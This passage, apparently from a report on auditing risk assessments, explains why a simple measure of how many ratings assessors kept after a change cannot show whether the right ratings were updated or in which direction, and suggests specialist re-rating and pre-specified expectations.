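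The gap can't show whether assessors changed the right answers. Suppose assessors replaced ten of the first 40 ratings, for a keep rate of 75%. If experts find that exactly those ten needed to change, and the assessors chose the right new ratings, that keep rate is perfect. If experts find that 20 needed to change, assessors left at least ten stale ratings in place. They could even have replaced ten correct ratings and kept all 20 stale ones.

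The gap also doesn't show whether the ratings rose or fell. All ten new ratings could be lower than the old ones, even though adding users had made the systems riskier. The department should count rises and falls separately, and have specialists re-rate some of the kept answers as well as the changed ones.

A small gap isn't always a bad sign either. A new group of users may not affect the risk of a data leak, in which case assessors would be right to keep that rating. The comparison works best if specialists decide beforehand which ratings each change should affect. The department can then look only at those ratings and ask assessors why they left any unchanged.
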